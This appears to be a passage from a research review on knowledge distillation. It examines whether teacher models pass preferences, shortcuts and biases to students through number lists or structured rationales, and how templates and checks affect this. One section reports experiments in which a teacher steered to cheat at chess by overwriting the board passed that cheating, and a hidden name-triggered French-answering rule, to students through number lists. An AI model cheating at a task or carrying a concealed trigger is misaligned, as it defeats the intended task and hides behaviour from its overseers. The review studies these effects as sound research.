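A teacher's preference can affect which list of numbers it writes, even when the format is very strict. Hadley and Gultepe kept only lists of positive integers below 1,000 with a consistent separator. This format leaves no room for an argument, an opinion or a stock phrase, but it allows about 10³⁰ different lists of ten numbers.

Work that Hadley and Gultepe summarise supports this explanation. It found that much of the student's learning comes from a small share of tokens, those where teachers with different preferences would write different things. How well a preference passes on therefore depends on how many free choices a format leaves the teacher, as well as how strict the format looks. Prasanna and colleagues could not pass on much of a preference through competition mathematics alone, even though mathematics solutions follow looser rules than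 number lists. They suggest that a mathematical solution leaves the teacher less freedom.

The same reasoning applies to rationales with a fixed structure. A program could confirm that every step is valid, but the teacher would still have chosen among many valid steps, orders and wordings.

### From preferences to shortcuts

A preference for owls is not a rule for solving a task. Cloud and colleagues also describe the traits they tested as simplistic, according to Nature Asia.

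*Beyond Owls* reports the closest case to a shortcut. The teacher played chess against an engine so strong that the teacher could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The researchers used a steering vector to make the teacher cheat, then had it write 100,000 lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with at most 7.3% for matched students trained on numbers from the same model with no steering or random steering. If cheating counts as a shortcut, as it did in Countdown-Code, inheritance was at least 51 percentage points. But these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, not from the text alone.

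In a second experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its probabilities for number lists answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, and never did so for prompts with men's names. A student trained on the lists alone needed 4.5 million of them to pick up the rule, and its rate peaked at 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. The rule resembles a shortcut in that one word determines the response, but answering in French does not help a model get the right answer.

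Plain text was even less effective at teaching a new skill. In another test, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A student trained on text alone explained none of it.

Zhang and Chen tested whether a student could inherit a teacher's mistake on one task by training on another. They taught an image classifier to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to match the classifier's outputs only on handwritten digits. In a tiny network with four hidden units, the student made the mistake about 41% as often as the teacher. This ratio fell in wider networks and was close to zero in convolutional networks, a standard design for images.

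No published experiment appears to have passed on a heuristic such as lexical overlap through unrelated data. One could train a teacher to rely on word overlap, have it write lists of numbers, and compare its student on HANS with a student trained on numbers from the original model. The letter-counting result gives some reason to expect an effect, because plain text strengthened an ability the student already had, and many models already lean towards word overlap. But that transfer also depended on a shared base. When *Beyond Owls* replaced the Qwen student with a Nemotron model, the Nemotron student counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for its matched student. Many distilled models, including the Qwen and Llama students of DeepSeek-R1, have a different base from their teacher.

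## Rationales held to a fixed structure or checked by a program

A strict format did not stop lists of numbers from carrying a preference. Unlike a list of numbers, a rationale states an argument, which a program can sometimes check. Developers impose four kinds of structural constraint on a teacher's rationales, often several at once.

| Constraint on | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The rationale fits a template | Two pieces of evidence, then a conclusion |
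| Grounding | Quotations come from the input | Every number in the rationale appears in the table the teacher read |
| Validity | A program can run the rationale or check its steps | A proof checker approves each inference |
| Production | The teacher follows a set procedure | The teacher solves all problems of one type by the same method |

### What the template asks for

For the earlier premise "The lawyer saw the actor" and hypothesis "The actor saw the lawyer", a template might tell the teacher to list the words the two sentences share, list any hypothesis words missing from the premise, and then give a label. A teacher that relies on lexical overlap would write that the shared words are "the", "actor", "saw" and "lawyer", that none are missing, and that the label is entailment. The inference is wrong, but the rationale fits the template and is grounded, because every word it lists is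 in the premise. A program that recounted the words would confirm the list.

A second template asks who did what to whom:

| | Who saw | Whom they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | the lawyer | the actor |
| Hypothesis | the actor | the lawyer |

If the teacher fills this in correctly but still answers "entailment", its label contradicts its table, and a program that compares the rows can reject the rationale.

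This suggests the hypothesis that a fixed structure keeps a shortcut out only when it requires the information the shortcut ignores. Lexical overlap ignores who did what, so the template has to record that. The second template would not help with every heuristic. For example, "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept", but the actor is the one sleeping in both sentences. To catch that error, the template would also have to record whether the premise says the event happened.

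No published distillation experiment appears to have tested this hypothesis. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) ran the nearest direct test in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*. They gave NLI models a graph of each sentence's meaning, including who did what to whom. An automatic parser produced the graphs in Abstract Meaning Representation notation. They trained BERT on MNLI with and without the graphs and averaged ten runs. Guessing would score 50% on HANS.

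| Input | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84 | 52 |
| Sentences and graphs, with the graphs written as text | 83 | 47 |
| Sentences and graphs, with a separate network reading the graphs | 84 | 49 |
| Graphs only | 74 | 51 |

The graphs did not help. Models given only graphs answered "entailment" on 98.3% of HANS examples, up from 94.7% for models given only sentences, so they relied on overlap even more. Models given both instead answered "non-entailment" about 87% of the time. For the version with graphs as text, these figures imply an accuracy of about 84% where the heuristics fail and only 10% where they work. Testing that model on the counterexamples alone would wrongly suggest that it had learned to interpret the sentences.

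GPT-4o, given the graphs in its prompt without any training, improved from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. Min and colleagues conclude that the graphs exaggerate small differences in wording, which makes the model more likely to answer "non-entailment" even when two sentences mean the same thing.

These results count against a simple version of the hypothesis, that making the information available is enough. They do not settle the stronger version, because the models received the graphs as input and never had to write or compare them, and no check rejected labels that conflicted with the graphs.

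Other ways of adding syntax have done somewhat better. *Improving Natural Language Inference with a Pretrained Parser* (2019) reports that features from a parser raised the HANS accuracy of four models by 1–3% and made their accuracy on the two labels more even. Min and colleagues changed the training examples instead of the input in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020). They report that this raised BERT's score on HANS from 57% to 65% and left its MNLI score unchanged.

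### Templates for reasoning

Thaker and Bresler (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation with Structured Chain-of-Thought for Text-to-SQL*, compared a template with free-form reasoning for turning questions into queries in the database language SQL. GPT-4o wrote either an ordinary rationale or a query plan, which lists the steps a database would take. For a question about the most popular film, the steps are to open the table of films, find the row with the highest popularity, and look up the title, year and director.

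The students were copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each trained on 1,000 examples in which GPT-4o's query had run and returned the right result. A label-only student trained on more than 9,000 correct queries.

| Training | Right result | No query that runs | Runs, wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 34.3 | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| Free-form rationale | 36.9 | 23.4 | 39.8 |
| Query plan (Struct-SQL) | 45.0 | 17.2 | 37.8 |

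Query plans beat free-form rationales by 8.1 points, and about three quarters of that gain came from fewer queries failing to run. For example, the student trained on query plans invented columns less often. A student that used a shortcut would more likely write a query that runs but returns the wrong rows, and those errors fell by only 2 points. The student trained on free-form rationales did slightly better on the hardest questions, at 27.5% against 25.5%, and also did better on queries that join several tables.

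The plan student wrote 3.6 times as much text as the free-form student, and no control separated the effect of structure from the effect of length. The comparison with the label-only student is also doubtful, because at test time that student got a prompt asking for a query plan, which it had never learned to write. When the free-form student got the same prompt, its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 29.2%.

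A template can also be much looser. In *Reasoning Scaffolding*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) labeled each step of DeepSeek-R1's rationales with one of seven signals, such as "contrast and concession" or "conclusion and summary". They based most labels on opening words like "but" and "therefore", and had a language model check the labels. The student learned to predict the next signal and write a step that fits it. The table shows how accurate a 14-billion-parameter student was when the signals came from different sources at test time.

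| Signals | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary rationale training) | 76.0 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 92.8 | 88.2 |
| Random | 77.6 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 92.9 | 89.4 |
| Predicted by a model | 84.3 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 93.3 | 91.8 |
| Reference signals | 85.8 | 88.7 | 91.7 | 94.2 | 92.8 |

The paper's headline scores for this student are in the last row, but they depend on reference signals, which nobody has for a new question. The third row is therefore a better guide to performance in practice. Predicted signals beat random ones by about 4 points on average, but random signals still beat ordinary training on four of the five tests. Part of the benefit therefore came from something other than the content of the signals, perhaps writing in separate steps.

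Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their signals mark the flow of a text rather than its logic. For example, "All the words appear in the premise, so the hypothesis follows" would count as a good conclusion step.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to remove what they call positional shortcuts, where a student copies steps in order without understanding how they connect. They shuffled the teacher's steps, hid some of them, and trained the student to restore the original. After two further stages of reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter student's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 11.3% and its answers were 27.4% shorter. These figures are for the whole procedure and do not show whether the student stopped copying. A student may be able to restore the order of "3 + 2 = 5" and "5 − 1 = 4" just by noticing that the result of the first equation appears in the second.

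### Quotations from the input

The two-step traces described earlier showed that a quotation from the input need not determine a student's answer. Still, in a survey of 100 participants by Bhambri and colleagues, the correct traces scored 4.86 out of 5 for helping readers understand the model's conclusion, compared with 3.31 for DeepSeek-R1's long rationales. But the long rationales produced the most accurate student in most cases, so a format that makes reasoning easy to audit may not be the best one to train on.

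Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring*, tested grounding on a larger scale. Their data came from a simulator of a motor-driven hinge that unfolds spacecraft parts in orbit. From a table of sensor readings, a model had to identify the fault, its severity, the remaining life of the hinge and the right maintenance. Eleven teachers received the correct labels and wrote justifications for them. A program kept a rationale only if it passed four checks:

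1. It had the right format, with two to four pieces of evidence and a paragraph of reasoning.
2. Every number in the evidence appeared in the table.
3. Its labels were correct.
4. It did not mention that the teacher had been given the labels.

The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter student on each teacher's surviving rationales, plus 2,400 examples with labels alone. Teachers with higher pass rates did not produce better students, though they should have if the checks measured quality. The rank correlation between pass rate and student score was 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with eleven teachers. One teacher passed 88% of the time, but its student produced readable output for only 62% of the test records, compared with 99% for the student of a teacher that passed 22% of the time.

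The number of surviving rationales predicted student score much better, with a correlation of 0.92. The count ranged from 111 to 2,044 and depended partly on how many rationales the researchers had requested from each teacher, so the effect of the teacher is hard to separate from the effect of more data.

A label-only student scored highest on the standard test, with an F1 of 0.868 compared with 0.780 for the best distilled student. However, it trained on 8,000 labeled records, while the best distilled student trained on 2,044 rationales and 2,400 label-only examples. The gap may come from the amount of data rather than from any harm done by rationales.

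The distilled students learned to quote accurately. At least 99.6% of the numbers in their evidence were real, even for the two students whose output was often unreadable. But a student can quote a real motor current and still base its diagnosis on something else, which Sun and colleagues say their check cannot rule out.

They also tested the students on different hardware, which is closer to a test for shortcuts. Accuracy fell by 16.3 points for the label-only student and 7.9 for the best distilled student, which left the two almost equally accurate. The distilled student may have relied less on quirks of the training hardware, but it also started with lower accuracy, and its score comes from a single training run. A clearer test would change one suspected cue at a time.

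### Checking the steps

*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) comes closest to testing a validity check against a known bias. The bias is the content effect, in which prior beliefs interfere with logic, as when a person or a model calls an argument valid because its conclusion sounds true. The paper's tool, LogicGuide, has a model translate the premises of a problem into formal statements, then allows only logically sound steps from them.

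LogicGuide sharply reduced content effects in the models that used it and raised accuracy by up to 35%. The researchers also retrained two models on their own reasoning, and the models improved when they trained only on reasoning that the tool had certified. This is encouraging for distillation, but the drop in content effects occurred while the tool was constraining the models. Measuring inheritance would require testing a student for content effects without the tool and comparing it with a matched student.

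A proof checker also does not check whether the text was translated correctly into formal logic. If a teacher translates "The lawyer saw the actor" as a statement that the actor saw the lawyer, the conclusion can be wrong even if every later step is valid.

#### Running a rationale on a different problem

A second kind of validity check asks whether the reasoning works elsewhere. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, apply it in four steps:

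1. A model solves a problem, and the researchers discard the rationale if the answer is wrong.
2. The model converts the rationale into a Python program.
3. For each of several problems with the same logical structure, the model replaces the program's inputs and leaves its logic alone.
4. A computer runs the new programs and compares their outputs with the correct answers.

If *ŷ*ⱼ is the output on similar problem *j* and *y*ⱼ is the correct answer, they keep the rationale when

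$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_j = y_j] \ge \delta$$

They usually set *N* to 3. The threshold δ determines how many of the similar problems the program must solve.

This check is much stricter than a filter that checks only the answer. On mathematics problems, it kept 52% of one model's rationales and 57% of another's, while the answer-only filter kept 86% and 93%. On logic problems, it kept 27% and 32%, compared with 63% and 71%.

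Ye and colleagues put the surviving rationales in a model's prompt as worked examples rather than training students on them. On GSM8K, the stricter check made almost no difference. On a harder variant of those problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 58.1% to 65.3%, but the surviving examples also included the programs. With programs added to examples that had passed only the correctness filter, accuracy was 62.1%, so the check itself accounts for about 3 of the 7 points. For Llama-3-8B, the total gain on the same problems was less than 1 point.

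The check can reject good reasoning when the conversion to code fails. When a much weaker model did the conversion, the check kept only 25% of the rationales. It can also pass bad reasoning, because the converting model may silently fix a mistake. Ye and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

More fundamentally, they describe the test as necessary but not sufficient, since a shortcut that works on all the similar problems will pass. For example, a program that follows the lexical overlap heuristic is right on about 89% of the MNLI pairs the heuristic applies to. If the three test problems were picked at random from those pairs, the program would get all three right about 71% of the time. If one of the three swapped subject and object, the program would always get that problem wrong. The test is therefore only as good as the problems chosen for it, and choosing good ones may require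 suspecting the shortcut in advance.

### Controlling how the teacher works

Lee and colleagues instructed teachers who could see the answer to derive it first, which constrains how the rationale is produced. HEAL's filter is closer to a check on whether the rationale is valid, though Zhang and colleagues call it a heuristic rather than a formal verifier.

Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, withhold such information from the teacher. One module explores a website and writes tasks, with hints about what success looks like. A second module attempts each task without seeing the hints, and a third uses them to judge the attempt. This should prevent the second module from fitting its reasoning to a known outcome. The judge passed 2,322 of 3,000 attempts, and a 9-billion-parameter student trained on them improved from 31.0% to 41.5%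 on WebArena, a test of tasks on websites. On a business platform absent from its training data, it improved from 33.3% to 51.5%, which makes it unlikely that the student merely memorised particular sites. But the study measured only success at tasks, and the judge was the same language model as the teacher, so it may miss the teacher's errors.

#### A bank of reasoning paths

*Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) constrains the teacher's choice of method. The teacher, GPT-5.1, first solves 5% of the training questions. The researchers group its methods by purpose to form a bank of short paths, such as "compute the unit rate, then combine quantities". For each new question, they retrieve the most relevant paths, and the teacher picks one and follows it. If it finds a new path that leads to a correct answer, that path can be added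 to the bank.

This method, D-RPC, produced more accurate students on average than five other ways of writing rationales. For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy over five tests was 73.8%, compared with 70.2% for ordinary rationales. For Qwen 3 1.7B, it was 73.2%, compared with 67.6%.

Yang and colleagues then kept the same prompt and output format but gave the teacher a random path or no path. In the table, AQUA is a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions.

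| Teacher's instructions | AQUA, Llama | AQUA, Qwen | MATH, Llama | MATH, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rationale | 64.0 | 59.9 | 41.6 | 49.2 |
| D-RPC, relevant path | 67.5 | 74.8 | 48.8 | 59.7 |
| D-RPC, random path | 65.8 | 73.9 | 48.9 | 60.1 |
| D-RPC, no path | 66.5 | 72.2 | 48.9 | 60.1 |
| D-RPC, relevant path and correctness filter | 65.8 | 74.3 | 48.8 | 60.4 |

On MATH, the students did as well when the teacher had no path, so the improvement over ordinary rationales must come from the rest of the prompt and the format. On AQUA, relevant paths raised scores by 1.0 and 2.5 points. The test has only 254 questions, so 2.5 points is about six of them, and these runs all used the same random seed.

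The bank did make the teacher's rationales less varied. The 9,609 AQUA rationales written without a path followed 4,495 different sequences of steps, while the 9,922 written with relevant paths followed only 435. The entropy of the sequences, a measure of their variety, fell from 10.9 bits to 7.2, which is like going from an even choice among about 1,900 sequences to one among about 140.

This uniformity could either limit shortcuts or spread them. If every path in the bank is sound, the teacher has fewer chances to improvise a bad one. But a new path only has to lead to a correct answer to join the bank, and on MNLI, "compare the words, then choose a label" would often do that. The teacher could then apply it to thousands of similar pairs. D-RPC's tests measured accuracy, so they would not reveal this.

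### Measuring the shortcut itself

A student model can be more accurate and still rely more on shortcuts. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that distilled models were more accurate on familiar tasks than models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, but relied on many more spurious features. Applying the same reinforcement learning to the distilled models did not eliminate this reliance. The study did not compare structured with unstructured rationales.

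*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers over One Year* (2026) uses a simple, direct measure of shortcut reliance in programs that classify encrypted network traffic. The researchers added a feature that matched the correct class in 90% or 100% of the training examples, then set it to a wrong value at test time and recorded how far the F1 score fell. Students that learned from a teacher's probabilities relied on the feature slightly less than students trained without a teacher, by 0.032. Model size had a larger effect. When the feature was 90% reliable, the small students lost about 0.19 and the much larger teacher lost 0.10.

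In another test, only the teacher saw the feature. Its student was as accurate as a student whose teacher had not learned the shortcut, but it was more overconfident, so it had inherited a side effect of the shortcut without learning the shortcut itself.

The same approach would work for rationales. A researcher could plant a cue and have a teacher that uses it write rationales under two templates, one that has room only for the cue and one that requires the evidence the cue replaces. The researcher would then change the cue at test time to measure how much the student relies on it. If the hypothesis about structure is right, only the second template should reduce that reliance.

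### How filtering can strengthen a shortcut

Every check that discards rationales also changes which questions the student is trained on. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer for 600 of 1,000 yes/no questions. The teacher is right on 95% of those 600 and on 50% of the other 400, perhaps because it sometimes uses the shortcut itself. A correctness filter keeps 570 rationales from the first group and 200 from the second. The shortcut now gives the right answer for 74% of the 770 remaining questions, up from 60% of the original set.

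In general, if the shortcut fits a share *s* of the questions, and the filter keeps a share *a* of the rationales where it fits and *b* of the rest, the new share is

$$s' = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

The shortcut gains whenever *a* is larger than *b*. No rationale has to mention it, and every answer in the filtered data is correct.

The right comparison is with correct labels for all 1,000 questions, which a label-only student could use. Dropping the filter would not help, because on a yes/no question where the shortcut is wrong, every wrong answer from the teacher matches the shortcut. The teacher's unfiltered answers would therefore match the shortcut on 570 + 200 = 770 of the 1,000 questions, or 77%.

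A structural check can add to the problem. Questions that the shortcut does not solve may need longer arguments, which have more places to fail the check. If a check passes 90% of the 570 rationales for questions the shortcut solves and 60% of the 200 for questions it does not, 513 and 120 remain, and the shortcut now fits 81% of the data. This could happen even if the check never passed an invalid argument.

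Developers can correct the balance if they know which questions matter. Keeping a random 300 of the 570 rationales alongside all 200 of the others would bring the share back to 60%, but would discard 270 examples. They could also have the teacher retry the failed questions, or include those questions with correct labels and no rationales. Thaker and Bresler similarly set quotas for different kinds of SQL query and kept sampling until they had filled each one. Their quotas kept complex queries in the data, but within each kind the filter still selected for questions that GPT-4o could answer, which they acknowledge skews the training data.
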